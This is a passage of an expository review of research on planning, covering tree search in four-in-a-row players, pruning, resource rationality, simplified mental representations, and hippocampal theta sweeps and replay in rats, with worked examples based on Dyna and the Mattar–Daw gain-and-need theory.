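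Suppose black is to move and has two reasonable options, which lead to positions with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model starts with the first and adds white's possible replies, which score 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White wants a low score and would choose 0.3, so black's first option is now worth only 0.3. The second option is now better, so the next round of search continues from there. This is *best-first search*, in which each round extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides.

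In each round, the model also prunes moves that score too far below the best one. After each round, the search stops with a fixed probability. If that probability were 0.05, the search would last 20 rounds on average. The model then plays the move with the highest value. To reproduce human mistakes, it adds random noise to its scores, occasionally plays a random move, and fails to detect some patterns, so it can miss an immediate win.

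Ten adjustable numbers control the model's behavior. For each participant, the researchers found the values that made the model most likely to produce that person's moves. Since depth is not one of these numbers, they measured it by running the fitted model on 5,482 positions and averaging the length of the line of play it finally considered best. The length counts both players' moves, so a depth of six means three moves each.

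In games between 40 people, the fitted model correctly predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves not used to fit it. The estimated planning depths were mostly between four and six moves. Another 30 people played against a computer in five sessions, and their depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move overall. They played slightly faster in later sessions, so longer thinking doesn't explain the added depth. Their rating on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, rose by 90 points. The researchers attributed 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The weights people gave to the patterns did not improve.

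Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth increased by a little under one move over 100 games. These players' weights did improve, perhaps because they had started out worse.

The estimated depth of four to six is less certain than the increase in depth. It is higher than players' own accounts and earlier estimates suggest. In the model, noise builds up along each line of play, so the later moves are only loosely planned. The model also stops searching at random, often after its decision is settled. When the researchers added a rule that stops the search once the decision is unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell, but they could not determine from people's choices alone how strict that rule should be. The link between depth and playing strength was more robust, and held in all 22 alternative versions of the model for which they could test it.

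### What chess players know

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether stronger chess players search deeper or just recognise more patterns. Kuperwajs and colleagues trace the dispute to Adriaan de Groot, who asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. He found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players, but the stronger players were better at rebuilding a position from memory. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon added scrambled positions to the memory test. Players remembered legal positions better than scrambled ones, which suggested that they remember familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks".

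Other experiments suggested that chess experts rely on search. Playing under time pressure or while counting backwards hurt experts more than novices, and both conditions should interfere with search more than with recognition. Some direct comparisons found that experts search more, but others did not. Nobody yet has a step-by-step model of how people plan in chess.

Van Opheusden's group found a possible link between pattern recognition and look-ahead, which *Searching for answers* (2023) presents as rival sources of expertise. They gave a memory test to 19 people who had practised four-in-a-row and 19 who had never played. In one position, the experienced players correctly rebuilt a three-in-a-row 84.2 per cent of the time, compared with 42.1 per cent for the newcomers. If practice makes such patterns quicker to see, a player can evaluate more positions in the same time and therefore search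 deeper.

### Stopping at a loss

In four-in-a-row, the model prunes moves with low scores, which is usually sensible. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people prune even when it costs them money. The 46 volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes. From each box, each key led to a fixed next box and brought a gain or a loss. A trial required two to eight moves, and eight moves allow 256 sequences. The largest gain was always 140. The largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group, and volunteers often had to take it to reach the largest gain.

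The researchers' model allowed a person to stop examining a sequence at any step and to treat everything beyond it as worth nothing. It had one stopping probability after large losses and another after all other outcomes. Suppose a loss of 70 leads to a gain of 140, for a total of 70. Someone who stops at the loss half of the time will, on average, value the sequence at

−70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0

This person would prefer a sequence that brings a gain of only 20.

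A model that searched every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of choices, while the best model with pruning predicted 91 per cent, though the second figure also reflects other additions to the model. In 40 of the 46 people, the estimated probability of stopping the search was higher after a large loss. The evidence of pruning remained after allowing for an alternative explanation, that people simply dislike losses more than they like gains. They did seem to weigh a loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain.

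People seemed to prune by reflex. Pruning did no harm in the group with losses of 140, because there was always an equally good route around the loss. It did the most harm in the group with losses of 70, yet the researchers found no difference between the groups in the tendency to prune. People with more symptoms of low mood pruned more after large losses, but all of the volunteers were healthy and their symptoms were mild, so this is weak evidence about clinical depression.

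Values learned earlier also interfered with planning. From one box, players could accept a loss of 20 to reach a place from which they could collect the largest gain. When at least two moves remained, they did this about 90 per cent of the time. When only one move remained, they could no longer collect the gain, but they still took the loss on about 40 per cent of trials, even though the other key would have given them 20.

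### When is another thought worth it?

Instead of listing shortcuts one by one, researchers can ask which shortcuts would make sense for someone whose thinking takes time and effort. This approach, *resource rationality*, treats each step of thinking as an action with a cost. A further step is worthwhile only if it might change the choice, and only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost:

value of computation = E[best value after thinking] − best value now − cost

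E stands for the average over everything the extra thinking might reveal.

Suppose a person must choose between a path known to be worth 5 points and one equally likely to be worth −10, −5, 5 or 10. The second path has an expected value of 0, so without further thought the first is better. Working out the second path's value would improve the choice only if it turned out to be 10, which would bring 5 extra points. The expected improvement is therefore 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 points, and thinking is worthwhile only if the person loses less than that by doing it. If the known path were worth 10, working out the second couldn't improve the choice, so any effort spent on it would be wasted.

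This calculation can go wrong if it considers only one step of thinking at a time. Suppose the known path is worth 10 and the other path contains two unknown amounts of the same kind. Working out just one of them can't make the other path the better choice. But if the first amount turns out to be positive, which happens half of the time, the person can go on to work out the second. This two-step plan brings an expected improvement of 1.25 points. Each step taken subtracts half a point, and the second is needed only half of the time, so the average deduction is 0.75 and the net benefit is 0.5.

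Researchers can't watch someone plan, but they can make people gather information piece by piece, a method called *process tracing*. In one such computer task, 95 people steered a cartoon spider through a web for three moves. Each place in the web held a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, which stayed hidden until the player clicked on it, and each click brought a three-second delay. Players could click only on places next to the start or next to one they had already revealed. On average, 81.5 per cent of their clicks extended a path that was the best so far or tied for best, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking.

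The players were more likely to stop when the best path was well ahead of the second best, as an ideal searcher would be, though they were less sensitive to this lead. They also stopped more readily when the best path was good in itself. On average, they earned only 0.92 points per trial less than the maximum expected from the same number of clicks. When the experimenters put the largest gains and losses at the ends of the paths and let people click anywhere, most people opened the ends first. When all places had the same range of rewards, people preferred to work forwards from the start, even when clicking elsewhere would have been just as good.

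Similar evidence comes from chess. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis of 12.5 million online games. Researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a deep search would improve on a shallow one in each position. Players spent more time where search was more useful, and stronger players showed this tendency more. It isn't clear how people do this. Calculating the exact value of every possible thought would take far more effort than the search itself, so they must use an approximation, perhaps one learned through practice.

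### Finishing with a stored value

Search doesn't have to reach the end of a path. In *plan-until-habit*, a person simulates a few steps and then uses a stored, model-free value for everything that lies beyond them. The value of a path searched for d steps is

discounted rewards on the d steps + γ^d × stored value of the state reached

Suppose the food in the four-box maze has moved from box 1 to box 3, and the rat has seen this only in the boxes, so its stored values for the west and east forks are still 9 and 3.6. If it looks two steps ahead, as far as the forks, it values the west exit at 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 and the east exit at 0.81 × 3.6 ≈ 2.92, and wrongly goes west. If it looks three steps ahead, it reaches the boxes, whose values are up to date. It then values the west exit at 0 and the east exit at 7.29, and goes east. Whether a short search is good enough therefore depends on how accurate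 the stored values are where the search ends.

Practice should also make planning shallower, because further search is less likely to change the choice as stored values become more accurate. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* therefore predicts that an agent gradually builds smaller search trees as it gains experience. Earlier theories had predicted an abrupt switch from planning to habit. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the scheme can also reproduce some results from the pruning task, including how reward size affects which branches people explore.

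This seems to conflict with the four-in-a-row findings, where practice made planning deeper. The difference may lie in the tasks. Someone who repeats the same few choices can learn a good value for each, whereas a board game keeps producing new positions. If practice also makes it quicker to evaluate a position, each step of search takes less time, so it becomes worthwhile to search more steps. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference, but experts could plan less in some tasks and more in others.

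### Making the problem smaller

Pruning and stopping early reduce the search through a problem. People can also leave things out of the problem before they start. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a simplified version a *construal* and give it a value:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR is the value of representation, C(c) is the number of details in the construal c, and U(π_c) is how well π_c, the plan made from c, works in the real task. Suppose a person loses one point for each step and one for each obstacle they keep in mind. An obstacle is worth including if forgetting it would force a four-step detour, but not if it is in a corner far from any sensible route.

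The researchers asked 161 people to guide a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles in a new arrangement, and then to rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported greater awareness of the obstacles that they should include according to the theory. Because they might have just noticed whatever was close to their path, the researchers designed new mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still determined which route was best. Afterwards, 78 people saw two possible obstacles and had to say which had been in the maze. The theory predicted their accuracy, and removing its predictions from a model with ten other predictors, including ones based on heuristic search, the successor representation and visual features, worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor.

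Memory after the event is only indirect evidence of what someone considered while planning, though the awareness results were similar when people gave their ratings before they moved. The theory also has a central puzzle, which is that calculating U(π_c) requires knowing how the simplified plan would do in the full maze, and that seems to take the same work the simplification should save. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good construals.

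Dividing a task into subgoals can shrink the search even more. Ten two-way choices in a row give 1,024 routes. If a traveller knows that a good route passes through a certain station after five choices, they need to compare only 32 routes to the station and 32 from there to the destination, or 64 in all. The benefit depends on choosing the right station. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* proposes that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for detailed planning, and reports that this account predicted people's choices well in a large experiment.

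In *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network* (Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues, 2016), people in a brain scanner planned journeys on an imaginary underground railway. Their behaviour suggested that they planned in terms of lines and changes as well as individual stations. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the premotor cortex, towards the front of the brain, was higher when the plan was more demanding to represent in this way.

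In *The representation and valuation of subgoals in the human brain* (2025), Grossman and colleagues scanned 29 people who had to reach a series of subgoals. They could decode the current subgoal from activity in the insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex while participants made decisions, and this information persisted over time. Several frontal regions also carried signals that matched the values in a model that plans with subgoals. These findings are correlations, and in *When breaking down helps you move forward* (2026), Liang and Klein-Flügge describe the computations as candidates.

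### Do people really search a tree?

A model can predict someone's moves without working the way that person thinks. A player with a good enough sense of patterns might, without searching, choose the same move a search would find. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed videos of games to 30 people, who correctly told human players from the model only 55.4 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the moves look alike, but not that people and the model choose them in the same way.

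Comparing models gives some evidence that people search ahead. A version that scored only the immediate moves predicted people's choices less well than one that also searched ahead. Their predictions differed most in positions where a player has to calculate many moves ahead to tell a good move from a bad one. But the researchers concede that people may use patterns missing from the model, and a richer set of patterns might reproduce some of the benefits of search.

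Response times and eye movements provide evidence beyond the moves themselves. The researchers fitted the model to people's choices, added the early-stopping rule, and used the size of its search to predict how long each person would take over each move. The average correlation with actual response times was 0.35. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares in the model's search correlated with where people looked, with an average correlation of 0.54. Squares up to seven moves into the model's best line helped to predict people's gaze. These results are hard to explain if people choose at a glance. Still, a difficult position may take longer however people choose, and a square that matters several moves later often matters now too.

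Changing the time available is a stronger test. When 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, their estimated planning depth rose with the time limit and was about 0.6 of a move greater at 20 seconds than at 5. The researchers had predicted this, since more time should allow more search. But the players did not play any better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns when they had longer to think.

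Process tracing records the order of a search, so researchers don't have to infer it from the final choice. But players in the spider task click to reveal numbers they could not have known, whereas chess players have to imagine each new position. The revealed numbers also stay on the screen, so players have little to remember. People may search differently when they have to plan in their heads.

There is fairly strong evidence that people compare possible futures several steps ahead, but weaker evidence for any particular search algorithm. Van Opheusden and colleagues needed pattern-based scores, tree search and lapses of attention to predict people's moves, but they chose best-first search as a simple representative of a family of models with those three features.

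## Does the hippocampus represent possible routes before a choice?

People's moves, response times and eye movements suggest that they compare several possible futures, but researchers cannot observe those futures directly. They have come closer in rats by recording from the hippocampus, a structure inside the temporal lobe that supports memory for places and events. Its activity sometimes corresponds to a place the rat has not yet reached. Researchers still disagree about whether the rat uses this activity to choose a route.

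### Locating a rat from its neurons

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire mainly when the animal is in one particular part of its surroundings. Each of these *place cells* has its own preferred area, or *place field*, and together the fields cover a whole maze. To decode the rat's location from a brief burst of activity, experimenters compare how well each possible location explains it:

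P(x | spikes) ∝ P(x) × Π f_i(x)^n_i e^(−τ f_i(x))

A spike is one electrical pulse from a neuron. f_i(x) is the average firing rate of cell i at location x, n_i is the number of spikes it fired in a time window of length τ, and Π multiplies the terms for all the cells. P(x) is the probability assigned to location x before counting the spikes. Researchers often set P(x) to be equal for every location, so that the estimate doesn't depend on where the rat actually is.

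Suppose a rat is in the start room of the four-box maze. One of its cells fires 20 times a second in the start room and twice a second at box 1, and another has the opposite pattern. In a tenth of a second, the first cell stays silent and the second fires twice. Each of those spikes is ten times as likely at box 1 as in the start room. The two cells' combined firing rate is the same in both places, so only the spikes affect the comparison, and together they favor box 1 over the start room by 100 to 1. But a rat that stayed in the start room would produce this pattern by chance about every 45 seconds, which is why researchers record from dozens or hundreds of cells.

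The decoded location departs from the rat's real location in two states. While the rat is moving or alert, the electrical activity of its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a pattern called the *theta rhythm*. Within each theta cycle, place cells fire in sequence, from those representing places just behind the rat to those representing places just ahead (Robinson and Brandon, 2021, *Skipping ahead*). These sequences are called *theta sweeps*. While the rat is eating, resting or asleep, its hippocampus produces *sharp-wave ripples*, which are short bursts of much faster oscillation, at roughly 110 to 250 cycles a second. During a ripple, place cells may fire in an order that traces a path through another part of the maze, which is called replay.

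Replay is also faster than the sequences in the theta rhythm. Theta sequences run about 10 to 15 times faster than the rat itself, and replay runs about 40 times faster (Johnson, 2008, *On the use of cognitive maps*). In one of Johnson's recordings, a rat sat at a feeder while its hippocampus replayed a maze in 220 milliseconds that took 10 to 12 seconds to run.

### Pausing at a junction

A rat at a junction sometimes stops and turns its head from one path to the other. Tolman and other psychologists studied this behaviour in the 1930s as *vicarious trial and error*. Rats do it most when they know the maze but not which way to go, and less as a route becomes habitual. In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, Johnson and Redish (2007) examined what the hippocampus does during these pauses by recording 237 cells from three rats on two mazes. One maze had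 four T-junctions in a row, and a rat that took a wrong turn at the last one had to travel more than three metres before it could try again. In the other, a tone told the rat which way to turn.

When a rat paused at the crucial junction, the decoded location moved ahead of the rat down one arm and then the other, not down both at once. These sweeps went forwards much more than backwards. They tended to go the way the rat was turning, though some went left while the rat moved right. Sweeps also occurred after a wrong turn, when an expected sound did not come and the rat had to decide whether to go back.

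Johnson reports that sweeps in the same experiments lasted about 0.15 seconds each and took up 9 per cent of the time rats spent at the junction. There were only 0.7 sweeps per lap on average, so even if every sweep had belonged to a pair, with one down each arm, pairs could have occurred on only about a third of laps. The recordings, from a few dozen cells, probably missed some sweeps, but they provide no evidence that the rats compared both arms every time they chose.

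In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) found a more regular pattern. They analysed 1,756 cells from 12 rats that had to alternate between the left and right arms of a forked maze. As the rats approached the fork, cells for the left arm and cells for the right arm could fire on alternate theta cycles, each lasting about 125 milliseconds. When the researchers decoded position from all the cells together, they found 141 periods of switching that lasted at least four cycles, 93 of which were individually unlikely to have occurred by chance. Many occurred while the rats were moving fast, without pausing or turning their heads.

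Individual cells skipped alternate cycles more when the rat was approaching the fork than when it was returning, as expected if the alternation were related to the choice. But the decoded arm did not reliably predict the arm the rat took. A rat comparing two routes should also represent the one it rejects, so this result is compatible with planning, though it means the sweeps cannot simply be a readout of a decision.

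Hippocampal activity also reflects the coming choice on a slower time-scale. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2021) reports that about 35 per cent of cells in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, fired more on outward journeys to one side than to the other. The researchers could use this activity to predict the rat's choice better than chance, even on the stretch of track that both routes shared. The hippocampus may therefore carry information about which arm the rat will take while sweeps continue to represent both arms.

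### Longer sweeps for longer journeys

If sweeps help a rat to plan, they should depend on where it means to go. Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, tested this with rats on a circular track, where they could wait for food at one feeder or run on to another. Sweeps reached further ahead when the rat was heading for a distant feeder than for a near one, and their length helped to predict where the rat would stop. When the rats arrived, sweep length no longer depended on where the journey had begun, so it seems to have reflected the distance still to go.

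Running speed complicates the comparison, because a rat may well run differently on a long journey. Gupta, van der Meer and colleagues (2012), in *Segmentation of spatial experience by hippocampal theta sequences*, had already found that sweeps extend further in front of a rat when it speeds up or runs fast. Looking further ahead also doesn't guarantee a better choice. In a task where rats had to remember where a reward was, place-cell sequences came to represent more of the path ahead as the trials went on. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021) found this increase on both correct and error trials, although the sequences differed in other ways.

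### Alternation without a choice

The alternation that Kay and colleagues saw at a fork may not depend on one. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, recorded from the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, where *grid cells* fire at regularly spaced locations. As rats roamed freely, sweeps pointed to the left of the rat's path on one theta cycle and to the right on the next. The sweeps extended into places the rats had never visited and could not enter, and they continued during dreaming sleep. The researchers interpret them as an automatic way of sampling the surrounding space.

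When rats ran through an M-shaped maze, the entorhinal sweeps alternated along the central stem and at the corners as well as at the decision point. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (2026) tested whether such a signal could be mistaken for planning. The researchers simulated entorhinal sweeps that went straight out to the left and right, regardless of the shape of a T-maze, and used them to generate spikes from place cells with fields on or near the maze. When they decoded these spikes, the sweeps appeared to run down the left and right arms in turn. This may be partly because a decoder whose map contains only corridors must assign all activity to a corridor, so a sweep that crosses empty space on the left can be decoded as running down the left arm.

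A simple mechanism could also produce the alternation. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (2025) describes a network in which neurons that have just fired strongly become briefly less responsive. After a sweep to the left, the cells for the right are therefore more responsive than the cells for the left on the next cycle. This process doesn't require any information about the rewards on either side.

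However, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) report in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* that the sweeps carry information about the direction of the goal. Neil Burgess, one of the team, suggests in *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2025) that this may solve the old puzzle of how the hippocampus encodes a goal as well as the animal's own position. In *Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations*, sequences in the theta rhythm of animals that were standing still preferentially represented distant places, especially the next choice in a memory task.

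These findings could all be correct. Sweeps might alternate around the direction of travel when an animal has no goal, and shift towards a goal when it has one. But a sweep towards a goal that the rat has already chosen is look-ahead without a search among options. Alternation between two arms was the best evidence in these recordings that rats compare options, and Vollan and colleagues' result weakens that evidence the most.

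### Replay before a journey

Place cell sequences during ripples provide separate evidence, because they occur when the rat is still and can trace much longer routes. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) gave four rats a task that they could not solve by repeating a practised route. The arena was two metres square and had 36 small wells. A rat first had to find liquid chocolate at an unpredictable well, then return to a "home" well for more. The home well moved to a new position each day, and no other well was used twice in the first 19 trials of a day, so each of these trips home began at a different well.

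The researchers recorded from up to 250 cells at a time. They identified 2,028 events in which the decoded location traced a smooth path across the arena while the rat was still. The events lasted about a tenth of a second on average, and almost all coincided with ripples. When the rat was away from home, these paths ended at the home well more often than at any other, even though the rats had spent more time at some other wells. The paths also resembled the route the rat was about to take more than the one it had just taken, including on the first 19 trials.

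The direction the rat was facing did not explain the match. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the events tended to follow that route and represented home less. A memory of a single earlier run could not have produced all of these paths. However, the arena had no obstacles, so plausible routes were roughly straight, and Pfeiffer and Foster left open whether replay could find a good path around barriers.

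In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015) looked for sequences through places that rats had seen but never entered. Four rats ran along the stem of a T-shaped track while a transparent barrier kept them out of the arms. The rats then watched an experimenter put food in one arm, and rested for at least an hour. Later the researchers removed the barrier and recorded the order in which 212 place cells fired as the rats ran through each arm. They then searched the earlier rest period for the same order.

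During rest, 7.37 per cent of the bursts of activity matched the baited arm, against 4.86 per cent expected by chance. For the other arm, 4.41 per cent matched, which is about what chance would produce. The baited arm had no advantage before the rats had seen the food. When the barrier came down, all four rats turned first towards the arm where they had seen food.

The difference from chance is small, and the sequences occurred during a long rest, well before any choice. They ran towards the end of the arm and away from it about equally often. Reviewers of Ólafsdóttir and colleagues' paper objected that a representation of the way to a reward should favour one direction, and pointed out that earlier studies had found sequences for future places without showing the animals any goal. The experiment is good evidence that food can influence which unexplored places the hippocampus represents,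 but weaker evidence that the rats were planning a route.

### Replay of places the rat does not choose

Two later experiments found no preference for the upcoming route. In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, Anna Gillespie and colleagues (2021) used a maze with eight arms in which the rewarded arm changed from time to time. Just before a rat chose an arm, replay favoured arms where it had found reward in the past and arms it had not visited recently, but did not favour the arm it then entered. The researchers interpret this pattern as a sign that replay helps to store memories.

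In *Reward revaluation biases hippocampal replay content away from the preferred outcome* (2019), Alyssa Carey and colleagues used a T-maze with food in one arm and water in the other. They made rats hungry on some days and thirsty on others. The rats chose accordingly, passing a version of the devaluation test, but their replay shifted the other way, towards water when they were hungry and towards food when they were thirsty. The shift was present before the rats had run the maze that day, so that day's visits could not have caused it.

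Someone who believes that replay serves planning can answer that a planner has to consider an option to reject it. That may be true, but if replay of the chosen route and replay of the rejected one both count as planning, we can no longer tell from the content of replay whether the rat is planning.

The results may differ because the tasks did. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats needed a new route home on almost every trial. Carey's rats had only two routes, both familiar, and had been hungry and thirsty often enough to learn a habit for each state. If replay helps rats work out new routes, it should match the coming route closely at first and less closely as the route becomes routine. Researchers could test this within a single task. Replay may also have other purposes, such as preserving memories or improving later choices.

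### Interrupting ripples and silencing cells

All the recordings described so far are correlational. A goal could shape both the replay and the run that follows, even if the replay had no effect on the run.

Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues (2012), in *Awake hippocampal sharp-wave ripples support spatial memory*, used timed electrical pulses to cut short the ripples of awake rats. The rats were learning to visit the arms of a W-shaped track in the order left, centre, right, centre. To choose the correct outer arm from the centre, a rat had to remember which outer arm it had visited last, whereas from either outer arm it only had to return to the centre. Interrupting ripples impaired the outward choices but not the returns, and pulses that came slightly too late to interrupt a ripple did much less harm.

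Awake ripples therefore contribute to some choices. But the outward choice depends on memory of the last visit as well as on any simulation of the next one, and losing either would produce the same errors. The pulses also stopped ripples regardless of which route they would have replayed. Jadhav's experiment did not test whether interrupting only replays of the left arm makes a rat choose the right arm more often, as it should if those replays help the rat to choose left. When researchers interrupt ripples, rats also pause and look between paths more often, which may mean that they compensate with another form of deliberation.

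Theta sweeps are harder to isolate. The medial septum, a small brain region, paces the theta rhythm. According to Robinson and Brandon, reducing the rhythm abolishes the sequences within it but leaves place cells' fields normal, and animals without normal theta do badly on tests of spatial memory. But silencing the septum also abolishes the regular firing of grid cells, so losing the sweeps is only one possible reason for the poor memory.

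Other experiments have altered what the hippocampus represents by disrupting its inputs. *A prefrontal-thalamo-hippocampal circuit for goal-directed spatial navigation* reports that damaging or silencing the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus, greatly reduced the differences in hippocampal firing that depend on the rat's route. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex has also weakened theta sequences and made rats pause less at junctions. These experiments show that what the hippocampus represents depends on these regions, but they do not show that the rat needs the hippocampal representation to choose.

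Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody (2017) tested planning more directly in *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*. They trained rats on a version of the two-step task, then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the upper part of the hippocampus. The rats' choices became less sensitive to whether a reward had followed a common or a rare transition. This sensitivity is the usual sign of model-based choice.

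Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that rats need the hippocampus for planning, but the rats could have solved the task without planning. The common and rare transitions stayed the same throughout a rat's training, so the rats could have inferred which side was currently better and followed a fixed rule, as one of Akam and colleagues' simulated agents did. Silencing the hippocampus could have disrupted that inference, or the rat's memory of the previous trial, without affecting any simulation of possible routes.

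*Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) tested whether rats need the hippocampus for the kind of task in which replay had closely matched the coming route. It used Pfeiffer and Foster's design, with a goal that stayed in place during a session while the starting point varied. Inactivating the hippocampus with muscimol had little effect on the rats' ability to reach the goal. The same treatment badly impaired their memory in a water maze, so the dose was strong enough to disrupt hippocampal function. In an open arena, a rat can use landmarks to head for a known place without working out a route, and it may do so even if its hippocampus has just replayed one. The paths that Pfeiffer and Foster decoded might therefore have predicted the rats' behaviour without being necessary for it.

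Evidence from people is closer to Miller's result. In *Hippocampal contributions to model-based planning and spatial memory* (2019), Oliver Vikbladh and colleagues studied people whose epilepsy surgery had removed part of one temporal lobe, including hippocampal tissue. On the two-step task, these patients relied less on model-based planning than healthy volunteers did. The impairment was greater in patients who had lost more of the right hippocampus, even after the researchers accounted for the total amount of tissue removed. Healthy volunteers who planned more also tended to be better at remembering locations relative to an environment's boundaries, and this link was weaker in the patients.

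The link between the impairment and the size of the hippocampal damage makes it less likely that epilepsy or surgery in general was the cause. But Feher da Silva and Hare found that the two-step task is sensitive to how well people understand it, and patients who had trouble remembering the instructions would also have seemed to plan less. The study also didn't record any sweeps or replay. It supports a role for the human hippocampus in choices that depend on a model of the task, but the hippocampus could be storing the model, simulating routes through it, or both.

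## Does the brain also plan when no choice is pending?

Rats replay routes while they eat, rest and sleep, when they have no immediate choice to make. This replay could improve their later choices.

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture shows how. A Dyna agent uses each real step twice, to update its stored values and to improve its world model. When it has time, it applies the same update to remembered or simulated steps, as the resting rat in the four-box maze did. Computer scientists call each such update a *Bellman backup*. With a learning rate of 1, it is

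Q(s,a) ← r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Here max picks the best action a′ available in the next state. Engineers train some artificial agents on imagined experience in the same way.

The order of the updates matters. The resting rat needed three times as many when it worked outwards from the start room as when it worked back from the boxes. Sutton's original agent replayed steps at random. A later method, *prioritised sweeping*, starts with the steps that lead to a state where something surprising, good or bad, has just happened.

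### Gain and need

In 2018 Mattar and Daw proposed a theory of which memory an ideal animal would replay next. According to *Exploring replay*, it combines Dyna with prioritised sweeping. The theory ranks every possible backup by how much it would add to the animal's future reward:

value of a backup = gain × need

*Gain* is the extra reward the animal can expect from each visit to a state because the backup has changed what it will do there:

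Gain(s,a) = Σ π_new(b|s) Q_new(s,b) − Σ π_old(b|s) Q_new(s,b)

π(b|s) is the probability that the animal takes action b in state s, and each Σ adds up all the actions available there. Both sums use the updated values, so the difference comes only from the change in policy. If a backup leaves the policy as it was, its gain is zero, however surprising the news.

*Need* is the number of times the animal expects to visit the state, with later visits counting for less:

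Need(s) = Σ γ^i P(the animal is in s after i steps)

These are the same predictions that a successor representation stores, read from the row for the animal's current location.

### Ten pellets at the end of a track

Suppose a track has three places, A, B and C, followed by a feeder. At each place the rat can run on or turn back, and turning back ends the run without food. The rat has never found food here, so all its stored values are 0 and it chooses at random. On one run it reaches the feeder and finds ten pellets. With a learning rate of 1 and γ = 0.9, this experience raises the value of running on at C from 0 to 10, but the values at A and B stay at 0.

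The rat is still at the feeder, and its next run will begin at A. The table shows what each possible replay would be worth at this point, counting only that run.

| Step replayed | New value | Gain | Need | Gain × need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to feeder | 10 (no change) | 0 | 0.2025 | 0 |
| B to C | 9 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 2.025 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before replaying the step from B, the rat would run on from there only half of the time, for an average value of 4.5. Afterwards it will always run on, for a value of 9, so the gain at B is 4.5. Replaying the step from A first would achieve nothing, because B would have no value to pass back. Once the rat has replayed the step from B, replaying the step from A would give that step a new value of 8.1. This replay has a gain of 4.05 and a need of 1, so it comes next, and the sequence runs backwards from the food.

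The products measure the improvement exactly. Before any replay, the rat had a one-in-four chance of reaching the food, and its next run was worth 2.025. The first replay raised that value to 4.05, and the second raised it to 8.1. Without replay, information about the food could not have reached A before the third run.

Now suppose the rat knows the track well and is waiting at A. No replay would change its choices, so the true gains are all zero. Mattar and Daw gave every step a tiny minimum gain, in case the world has changed. If this minimum counts as one unit, replaying a single step is worth 1 unit at A, 0.9 at B and 0.81 at C, so the rat's replay begins at A.

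The model also allows a replay to extend the one before it. Adding the step from B re-evaluates both steps using what lies beyond them. The model adds their gains and multiplies the total by the need at B, giving 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 units, which is more than it would get from repeating the step from A or jumping to C. Adding the step from C then gives 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 units. The sequence runs forwards because need is highest just in front of an animal that is about to set off.

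### Does real replay follow these rules?

Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki found that in rats on a straight track, forward sequences mostly occurred before a run (841 of 887) and reverse sequences mostly occurred after one (395 of 464).

The effect of reward is a more demanding test. Ambrose, Pfeiffer and Foster sometimes quadrupled the reward at one end of a track and sometimes removed it. Reverse replay became more frequent after the increase and less frequent after the removal, while forward replay changed little. Prioritised sweeping would trigger replay after either surprise, but gain depends on whether the new information can improve a choice. Removing the reward gives the rat no reason to change course if it has nowhere better to go. A larger reward does produce some gain in Mattar and Daw's simulations, because the simulated rat sometimes picks the worse action, but less often as the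 better one becomes more valuable.

The theory also predicts that learning about a bad outcome will trigger replay when the animal can act on the information. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, rats that had received shocks at one end of a track later replayed the path into the shock zone and then stayed out of it. All these results were available before Mattar and Daw published their theory, so they are weaker evidence for it than successful predictions would be.

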